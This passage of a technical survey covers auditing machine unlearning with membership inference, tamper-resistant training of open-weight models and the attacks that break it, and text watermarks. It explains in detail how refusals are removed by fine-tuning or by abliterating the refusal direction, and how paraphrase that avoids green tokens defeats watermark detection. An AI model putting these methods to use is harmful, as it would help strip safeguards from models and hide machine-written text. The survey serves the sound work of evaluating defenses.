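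Before any unlearning, a simple attacker and U-LiRA both guessed right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or SPARSITY, the simple attacker fell below 55%, so the unlearning appeared nearly successful. But U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times as large, so if the simple attacker scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The unlearning therefore had some effect, but much less than the weaker audit suggested. The comparison also favored the simple attacker, because it learned its rule from labeled outputs of the model being audited.

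The gap was wider on PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 additional ones made up of random strings, invented personal information and false answers. They then unlearned one of these three sets at a time, using either gradient ascent on that set or further training on the rest. With further training, U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below 80% on the personal information or the false answers. The random strings became hard to detect after two passes through the data, but further unlearning made them easier to detect again because their loss became abnormally high. These tests used only ten comparison models per group, so the exact percentages are less certain than those for the image classifiers.

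Hayes and colleagues also tried to design an unlearning method that would withstand their attack. The method stopped unlearning a string once its probability fell to the level typical of models that never saw it. But unlearning the other strings kept lowering that probability, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

Few real attackers could carry out U-LiRA, since it requires knowledge of the training procedure, similar data and enough computing power to train many models. That would be a reason to discount its results if the developers of these methods had promised protection only against weaker attackers, but most published no threat model. They claimed that their unlearned models were similar to retrained ones, and whether that is true doesn't depend on an attacker's abilities. U-LiRA refutes that claim, though it doesn't show how often an outsider could expose someone in practice.

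Deletion can also harm people who didn't request it. Hayes and colleagues found that after SCRUB or SPARSITY, more than half of the retained pictures became easier to identify as training data, probably because these methods train on them again. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report added risk to retained records in tests of five unlearning methods on six datasets. Their attacker compares the model's predictions before and after unlearning. Earlier work had used the same comparison to identify which records a company had deleted, according to *SMI* (2026). Anyone who kept access to the old version of a model could learn something from the deletion.

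### The records that an average hides

Reporting only balanced accuracy can make a strong attack look harmless. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 deleted records and 10,000 that the model never saw. The attack flags 200 of the deleted records (2%) and 10 of the others, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is (2% + 99.9%)/2, or about 51%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet 200 of the 210 flagged records were deleted ones. The attacker can be about 95% sure about each flagged record, so the people behind those 200 records have no meaningful protection.

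Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that reporting the share of records detected at a low false positive rate, as many researchers now do, is still not enough. They studied defenses against ordinary membership inference, not unlearning, but their argument applies equally to deleted records. Their extreme example is a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Its score improves as the dataset grows, even though that person has no privacy at any dataset size.

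Exposure also varies widely within real data. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the exposure of each picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of the training pictures overall but identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land. A model can't fit the labels of these pictures by learning general rules, so it memorises them.

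Training thousands of models for every audit would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models. They retested five privacy defenses this way. The share of planted records identified was 2 to more than 50 times the share for randomly chosen pictures. One defense, which trains a student model only on synthetic pictures, had seemed among the most private of the five. LiRA identified 72% of the mislabeled pictures planted in that defense's training data, although the student was never trained on them.

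Testing some of the defenses properly also required attacks designed for them, as it did for the image-classifier defenses of 2018. HAMP, for instance, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the same order. Standard LiRA, which relies on those scores, identified 2.1% of the training pictures. Another attack identified nearly three times as many by checking only whether the model correctly labeled altered copies of the pictures.

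Differentially private training did better than all five defenses. It limits how much any single record can change the weights at each step and then adds random noise, which gives a provable bound of the same form as the one for unlearning. To keep accuracy at 88%, Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that the bound was worthless, with ε above 3,000. Even so, HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as differentially private training and was slightly less accurate.

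Hayes and colleagues also report mostly averages over many deleted pictures, so by the standard of Aerni and colleagues, an accuracy of around 60% may still understate how exposed the worst-protected records were.

### A competition with a stricter audit

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which ran from September to November 2023, was an attempt to build per-record measurement into the test from the start. The 1,121 teams had to make a network that estimates people's age from photographs forget some of those people, in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. For each deleted photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They tried many thresholds, kept the one that separated the two groups best, and used its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to estimate ε:

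ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

With δ at zero, the formula gives ln(0.02/0.001), or about 3.0, for the attack that caught 2% of deleted records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would give zero for retraining, so it shows the leak that balanced accuracy missed. Each photograph's score halved with every 0.5 increase in ε̂, and the organisers reduced the total for any loss of accuracy on the retained or test photographs.

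Triantafillou and colleagues later reran seven of the top entries with more models, and several scored higher than the best published methods. They call this substantial progress but point out that the contestants had tuned their methods to this score, while the published methods were developed for other purposes. On a second dataset, only some of the top entries still beat the published methods. The entry that scored highest on forgetting had deleted 99% of the network's weights, which reduced its accuracy.

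The audit also took a lot of compute, because measuring whether unlearning had worked required many retrained models. A company that had to do this for every deletion request could simply retrain once instead. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest testing a method thoroughly once and then reusing it, which is safe only if the method works equally well on new deletions. Audits that need less compute therefore remain common. For example, *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses a single logistic-regression attacker for all records.

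A simple audit can still be useful. If a crude attack succeeds, the unlearning has failed, and no further test is needed. Hayes and colleagues also found that the simple attacker and U-LiRA ranked the methods in a similar order, so a weak attack may be enough to choose between two of them. But no attack, including U-LiRA, can certify that a record is gone, because an attack can only set a lower limit on the leak. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models fell into two clusters, which a normal distribution fits badly. U-LiRA, which assumes a normal distribution, guessed right 58% of the time, and a version without that assumption did so nearly 80% of the time.

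Only a proof can give an upper limit on ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to compute lower limits, and finds very small values for methods with a mathematical guarantee but values in the tens or higher for many methods without one. An ε of 10 allows an outcome to be about 22,000 times more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Hayes and colleagues note that existing methods with a guarantee don't scale.

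Poisoned data allow a more direct test of unlearning, because the records' influence is visible in the model's behavior. In a poisoning attack, someone plants records that corrupt the model, such as pictures with false labels or with a hidden mark that triggers a wrong answer. *MUBox* (2025) tests whether unlearning undoes the damage when the owner has found every poisoned record. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, the results varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, so even such an owner can't assume that unlearning will repair the model. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

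### Whether the attack works on language models

All these audits depend on membership inference working on the model, which has been disputed for large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that existing attacks barely beat guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times, so each document leaves little trace. Many earlier successes turned out to be artefacts, because the testers had used texts from after the model's training as the "never seen" group and the attacks could succeed by recognising newer texts.

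Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, replied that the attacks do work, but only if the tester pools weak signals from many documents. That could help a publisher who suspects that a company trained a model on the publisher's whole archive, but it is of little use to a person who wants to know whether one message was in the training data.

Attacks on language models had mostly been weak, because LiRA needs many comparison models and pretraining even one takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. With realistic training,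 LiRA clearly beat chance but stayed below 0.7, and it reached only 0.553 on the largest model. Repetition made the attack much more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model saw half as much text twice.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently flagged as training data for one of these models, 713 really were. But the model had a negligible chance of reproducing any of them, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore learn that a text was in the training data even when extracting the text itself is impractical.

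Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, since developers fine-tune on small datasets and often train on them several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its attack, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack and about 0.6 for attacks without a comparison model. On one dataset, the attack identified 2.6% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, four times as many as the next best attack. These rates are close to those in the worked example.

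This largely settles the dispute for models of the sizes tested. On those models, the attacks are weak on text seen once in pretraining and strong on text used in fine-tuning. Testers auditing unlearning should therefore run the attack on the model before the deletion as well as after it. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attackers guessed right 78% of the time before the deletion, so a drop afterwards was informative. If an attack can't find a pretraining document even before the deletion, its failure afterwards is no evidence that the unlearning worked.

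## Training open-weight models to resist fine-tuning

Most of the attacks that restored unlearned knowledge changed the model's weights or activations, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. The developer can't filter the prompts sent to a downloaded copy, monitor its conversations or recall it if its safeguard proves weak. Any protection therefore has to be built into the weights and survive further training.

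### Why refusals disappear

Developers usually add refusals late in a model's training, when the weights already contain most of the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights and that safety training pushes harmful abilities aside without removing them. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on a few harmful questions with compliant answers therefore has to teach it little beyond answering instead of refusing. Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, because it does nothing to preserve the refusals.

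More refusal training doesn't help a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse 10,000 more unsafe questions, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The model scored about 0.75 after every attack, while the original Llama-2-7B-chat scored between 0.47 and 0.74.

No defense can stop an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could train a new model without safeguards. Defenders therefore try to make removing the safeguard take too much computation, usually measured in fine-tuning steps, or updates of the weights. Rosati and colleagues also require that the defended model keep its general abilities, resist fine-tuning on harmful data that the defenders didn't use, and remain trainable for harmless purposes.

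Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare limited claims about a safeguard's durability to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable, but a buyer knows what protection to expect.

### RepNoise: scrambling the activations

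The RepNoise defense of Rosati and colleagues tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. It minimises a loss with three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. It is subtracted, so training makes these answers less probable, as in gradient ascent. ℓ_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

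The noise term rests on an argument from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces and Y the model's output. Mutual information, I, measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The model computes Y from Z, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), which means the output can't contain more information about the text than the activations do. If the activations were pure noise, the right side would be zero and the output would be unrelated to the text. Gradient ascent alone changes the output but may leave useful structure in the activations, which fine-tuning can quickly reuse. Unlike RMU, which disrupts the activations of one layer, RepNoise works on every layer.

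Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The harmfulness score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the defense's noise term, it rose as high as 0.77.

A control experiment makes it doubtful that RepNoise works by removing information. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, a network with random weights and no prior knowledge had learned to imitate harmful text well enough to score at least 0.82. If RepNoise had only erased knowledge, the defended model should have been no harder to train than this network, yet it scored no more than 0.13 after the same attacks. Something in its weights was probably obstructing training. An attacker may be able to get around such an obstruction, as attackers of image classifiers got around obfuscated gradients.

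### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to attacks on weights. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), solves this problem:

min over θ of λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) is what they become after someone fine-tunes them. L_TR is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities, and the two λ are weights. Unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which used the worst attack it could find, TAR averages over a chosen set of attacks, written E_attack. For hazardous biology, the training works as follows:

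1. An unlearning method called Random Mapping pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. This alone brings accuracy on the WMDP biology questions down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to 61.6% on average.
2. The program simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, drawn from a set of six.
3. At several points along the attack, it computes L_TR on hazardous text that the attack didn't use, and the gradient that would lower it.
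4. It discards the attacked weights and applies these gradients to the original ones, together with the gradient of L_retain. It then returns to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

In step 4, TAR approximates the gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. TAR can then use the gradient computed after the attack to update the weights from before it. An exact gradient would have to account for how a change in the starting weights affects all 64 updates, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

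The choice of L_TR also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Entropy, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token, worked better. Training for high entropy throughout the simulated attack kept the attacker's loss high to the end.

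TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks varied in data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, and whether they trained all the weights or a small added set. By default, each ran for 500 steps. The biology attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The same attacks raised the accuracy of a model defended with RMU from 31.2% to 64.9%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of guessing.

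Tamirisa and colleagues reported several weaknesses in their method, TAR. It lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 10.6 points on average. Its resistance was uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and against learning rates not covered in training. A version meant to protect refusals achieved little. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before tampering, this version was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%). Innocent users who fine-tuned the biology version could end up with a poor model if their data contained some of the hazardous text.

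An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous data had broken earlier versions of the defense. Adding a 64-step form of that attack to the training reduced accuracy under the 500-step attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is encouraging for a defender who knows which attack is coming, but it also suggests that protection depends heavily on which attacks the training includes.

### SEAM: making the attack backfire

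SEAM, which Wang and others published in 2025, is meant to let harmful fine-tuning go ahead but ruin the model in the process. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its central term as

L_SD = cos(g_harm, g_benign)

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign the gradient of the loss on useful ones. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

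An attacker moves the weights by −η·g_harm, where η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on useful answers changes by about −η·‖g_harm‖·‖g_benign‖·cos(g_harm, g_benign), where ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient. If both gradients have length 2 and η is 0.01, the step lowers this loss by 0.04 when the cosine is 1, so harmful training slightly helps the model, and raises it by 0.04 when the cosine is −1. After many steps with a cosine of −1, the attacker would have a model that no longer refuses but is also useless.

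SEAM combines this term with one that makes harmful answers less likely and one that trains the model on refusals. The refusal term also has to preserve the model's general abilities, because SEAM has no separate loss for keeping useful answers intact.

The calculation holds only near the weights where the developer computed the gradients. Both gradients change as the attack moves the weights, so gradients that oppose each other at the start may no longer do so a hundred steps later. SEAM's training also doesn't defend against attacks that don't use gradients.

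### The same attacks, run again

Qi and colleagues tested the released RepNoise and TAR models, using only fine-tuning attacks of the kind each defense was meant to resist. They began by repeating the original experiments. The original RepNoise code always presented the attack data in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

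Researchers re-evaluating TAR ran three of the original attacks five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the model's accuracy before unlearning. An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, and if each has a one-in-three chance of success, five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

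Both defenses also did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning program with a widely used standard one. They found that in some failed attacks on TAR, the first few updates were enormous, which probably damaged the model too badly for it to recover. An attack that began with smaller updates restored most of the accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed that whenever TAR withstood an attack, the model also lost much of its general knowledge. This fits the same explanation, because enormous updates would damage the whole model, not only its knowledge of biology.

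Qi and colleagues raised the WMDP accuracy of TAR's first released model from about 25% to more than 45% without tampering with the model. They put the questions into its usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to hazardous text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They released a corrected model without this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

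It had other side effects too, which Qi and colleagues found by testing a wider range of abilities:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last row covers harmful requests in general. TAR was meant to keep fine-tuning from recovering the model's hazardous biology knowledge, but it had apparently also weakened the refusals that Meta had trained into the model.

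Neither RepNoise nor TAR removed the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on TAR's own retain set, which should contain nothing hazardous, largely restored its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Łucki and colleagues had already found the same problem with RMU.

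Qi and colleagues also criticised TAR's use of averages. The first version of the TAR paper counted 28 attackers, only two of which used the parameter-efficient method that largely broke the defense. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker who tried all 28 would get 65%.

Qi and colleagues advise developers to state exactly which changes to the model a defense should withstand, to test it with attacks designed for it, and to repeat every attack with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper, narrowing their claim from resistance for up to 5,000 steps to resistance for hundreds. They also found that a bug had made their test attacks reuse data orders from TAR's training. After fixing it, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of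 the data, but reported consistent resistance for 500 steps. Qi and colleagues ran their repeated attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim but not the revised one. The revised claim still has exceptions, such as attacks that use parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

### A search for the best attack on each model

Testing a few attacks by hand can miss stronger ones. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two use only harmless data, and one alters internal representations while the model runs. A program then scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

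Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most a tenth. Without this rule, they could have counted attacks that make a model comply with every request but leave it with too little knowledge to be dangerous. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack.

All 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74 under their worst attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests. Only TAR noticeably lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and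 the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing replies, some of TAR's apparent resistance may reflect a less capable model.

Testing released models could put a defense at a disadvantage if it suited one model badly, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models each, using the developers' recommended settings. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four other defenses left that average within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two made the Llama models nearly useless on MMLU-Pro, yet those models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

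These results agree with a wider comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and others, 2025). According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of it, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but second-party tests found that the best defenses withstand only several hundred. TAR's own training simulated about 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64) to gain resistance on the order of hundreds of steps. A few hundred steps is little work for a determined attacker, who has to succeed only once and can then share the altered model.

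### Attacks that need no training

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM are all designed to stop attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed without fine-tuning. They trained copies of several small open-weight models with TAR and SEAM, then tried two known methods that involve no further training. One supplies the beginning of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The other, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove an internal direction that the model uses to refuse.

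Across the models and three sets of harmful requests, these methods raised the attack success rate, the share of requests that got a harmful answer, from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Editing the weights was by far the more effective of the two on the largest model:

| Model | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, edited weights | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
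| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| The same with SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| The same with TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

TAR and SEAM did not protect against removal of the refusal direction because both defend against training on harmful data. TAR trains the weights so that the usual updates on such data fail, and SEAM makes those updates damage the rest of the model. An attacker can remove the refusal direction without making these updates. The harmful knowledge is still in the weights, and the edited model no longer has the direction that made it refuse.

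The figures somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve with a single edited model, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edits and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. With only the edit that had done best on separate requests, the success rate on BeaverTails was still 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, about the same as without an attack. TAR's results are also uncertain. For HarmBench, the third set of requests, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on TAR, and 29% before any attack. In addition, the copies of TAR were trained against attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while the original used 64.

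TAR's stated threat model gives attackers unrestricted access to the weights, but Tamirisa and colleagues state that they consider only fine-tuning. The weight edits are therefore consistent with their claim about fine-tuning, but they show that this claim is too narrow for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because people who download it will use whichever method works.

Kuo and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning attacks on five defenses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time without a defense, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM's result is surprising because SEAM is meant to ruin a model that is attacked, and a ruined model should seldom give answers that count as harmful.

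As a remedy, they propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds simulated weight edits to the training, much as TAR adds simulated fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning further, to 43.0%, and that of weight edits from 83.0% to 67.0%. The developers measured these rates themselves, and both are still high. This section covers only some of the defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues cite more than twenty papers on the subject, including several from 2026.

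### What partial resistance is worth

The defenders' best argument is that many people who weaken a model's safeguards are neither skilled nor malicious. A company may accidentally remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on customer conversations, or a few harmful examples may slip into a large dataset. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against such cases would be useful, as long as developers say that this is what it is for. In one experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, which raised its accuracy by five points in economics and only two in hazardous biology.

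Hossain and colleagues found more support for this argument when they limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They adjusted the settings of two defenses against the strongest such attack on each undefended model, then searched again for the best attack on the defended models. Booster, another defense that trains against simulated attacks, lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The adjusted settings also usually did less damage to general abilities. Against the full-strength attack, every version still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

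Defenders may also gain resistance by using more compute in training. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer. That may raise the number of training steps an attacker needs, but it wouldn't help against weight edits that require no training.

Partial resistance is therefore more useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service than to one that publishes weights. The service can limit the number of steps, inspect the data and withdraw a model if a defense fails. If an open-weight model could help someone cause serious harm, developers have no good reason to assume that any of the defenses tested will keep the hazardous knowledge out of reach. Kuo and colleagues conclude that such models need defenses that eliminate the knowledge itself. Unlearning by fine-tuning has not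 reliably done that, so filtering hazardous text out of the data before training becomes more attractive.

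## Text watermarks and their removal by rewriting

A watermark makes a model's text recognisable afterwards, but doesn't stop the model from producing harmful text, as unlearning and tamper-resistant training are meant to. The provider plants a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that a program can find but a reader won't notice. Teachers or social media platforms could then identify machine-written essays, fake reviews and propaganda. Most schemes change how the model picks its next token, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave that change out. These schemes therefore suit served models, and the attacker here is a user of such a model who wants its text without the mark.

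### Counting green tokens

The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works like this:

1. Before the model writes a token, the program applies a hash function to the preceding token or tokens, usually together with a secret key. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. The program uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share *g* of all tokens, for example half.
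3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token from the altered scores, and the procedure starts again with new lists.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If the model is undecided between two equally good words and only one is green, the probability of the green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if "Obama" follows "Barack" with a probability of 99.9% and is red, its probability only drops to about 99.3%. The watermark is therefore strong where the model has many good options, but it almost disappears where there is only one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler version that bans red tokens outright, which could prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

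To find the watermark, a detector repeats the first two steps for each token of a text and counts the green ones. It needs the hash function and the key but not the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T·g·(1 − g))

where G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens and g the green share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations. If the detector flags texts with z above 4, it wrongly flags about one in 30,000 texts written without the watermark. Repeated phrases could inflate the count, so the detector can count each only once.

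Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked texts about 200 tokens long when half the vocabulary was green and δ was 2. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, such as sports results in a fixed format or passages the model had memorised. If a question has only one acceptable answer, that answer can't carry a watermark because the model has no alternative wording to choose.

### What rewriting does to the count

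Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a watermarked text has 200 tokens, 70% of them green. Then G is 140, the expected count without a watermark is 100, and z is 40/7.07, or 5.7, well above the threshold.

Suppose someone then rewrites the text, and the signal survives in 30% of the tokens, for instance in phrases the rewriter kept. Those tokens are still 70% green, while the new ones are green only half the time. The expected green share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%, or 56%, which makes z about 1.7. Roughly one in twenty human texts would score at least that high, so a detector could not flag the rewritten text without an unacceptable rate of false positives.

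However, the surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, and chance fluctuations grow only with its square root. At a green share of 56%, z reaches 4 after about 1,100 tokens. In general, if the green share is g(1 + ε), the length needed is

T = z²(1 − g) / (ε²g)

In the example, ε is 0.12. Halving the surplus quadruples the length of text needed to detect it, but any remaining surplus is detectable in a long enough text.

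In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded manual paraphrasing from their threat model because of the work it takes. They assumed that attackers have only weaker models for automatic paraphrasing, since someone with an equally good model wouldn't need the watermarked one. They also tested an attack that used a smaller model to replace words. Replacing 10% of the words hardly affected detection. Replacing up to 30% removed the watermark more often but roughly tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it.

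Their fuller reply, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), proposes judging a watermark by how much text the detector needs. GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, a model trained for paraphrasing, rewrote watermarked texts completely. With originals of about 600 tokens, the detector still scored a random rewritten text higher than a random human one more than 90% of the time. Fourteen graduate students also tried to remove the watermark by hand, with prizes for the best. They did better than the models, but the detector still identified their rewrites after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

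Eight hundred tokens is around 600 English words, so the reply is reasonable for essays and reports but doesn't help much with product reviews or social media posts. The rewriters also knew nothing about how the watermark worked. The words they introduced were green about as often as chance predicts, so every phrase they kept added to the surplus of green tokens. If a rewriter can tell which tokens are green and avoid them, ε falls to zero or below, and no amount of text is enough to detect the watermark.

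### Learning the green lists

The green lists are easier to learn when fewer preceding tokens determine them. With one preceding token, the same word always produces the same list, so an observer can find out which words follow it unusually often, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues themselves pointed out. Using more preceding tokens gives far more lists to learn, but changing a single word then changes the lists for several words after it, which makes paraphrasing more effective at removing the watermark.

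Two later schemes prioritized surviving paraphrase. Unigram uses one fixed green list, so changing a word doesn't affect whether the tokens around it count as green. SIR computes its lists from the meaning of the preceding text and is meant to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (Rastogi and Pruthi, 2024) tested both schemes against an attacker who sees only the model's output. The attacker compares how often words occur in 200,000 tokens of watermarked text and in ordinary human writing, uses the differences to predict most of the green tokens, and then has DIPPER avoid those tokens while paraphrasing.

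| Share of 200-token texts detected, at a 1% false positive rate | Unigram | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 99.3% | 93.3% |
| Light paraphrase | 88.7% | 45.5% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 62.8% | 24.0% |
| Light paraphrase that avoids green tokens | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Heavy paraphrase that avoids green tokens | 0.2% | 3.8% |

Light paraphrasing already halved SIR's detections, even without any knowledge of its lists. SIR varies its lists with the meaning of the text to make them hard to learn. Rastogi and Pruthi found that this worked only on text resembling its training data. On other text the lists were nearly the same whatever the passage meant, so the attacker again faced something close to a fixed list. A similar scheme, Adaptive Text Watermark, generalised better, and the same attack reduced its detection rate by only about 10%.

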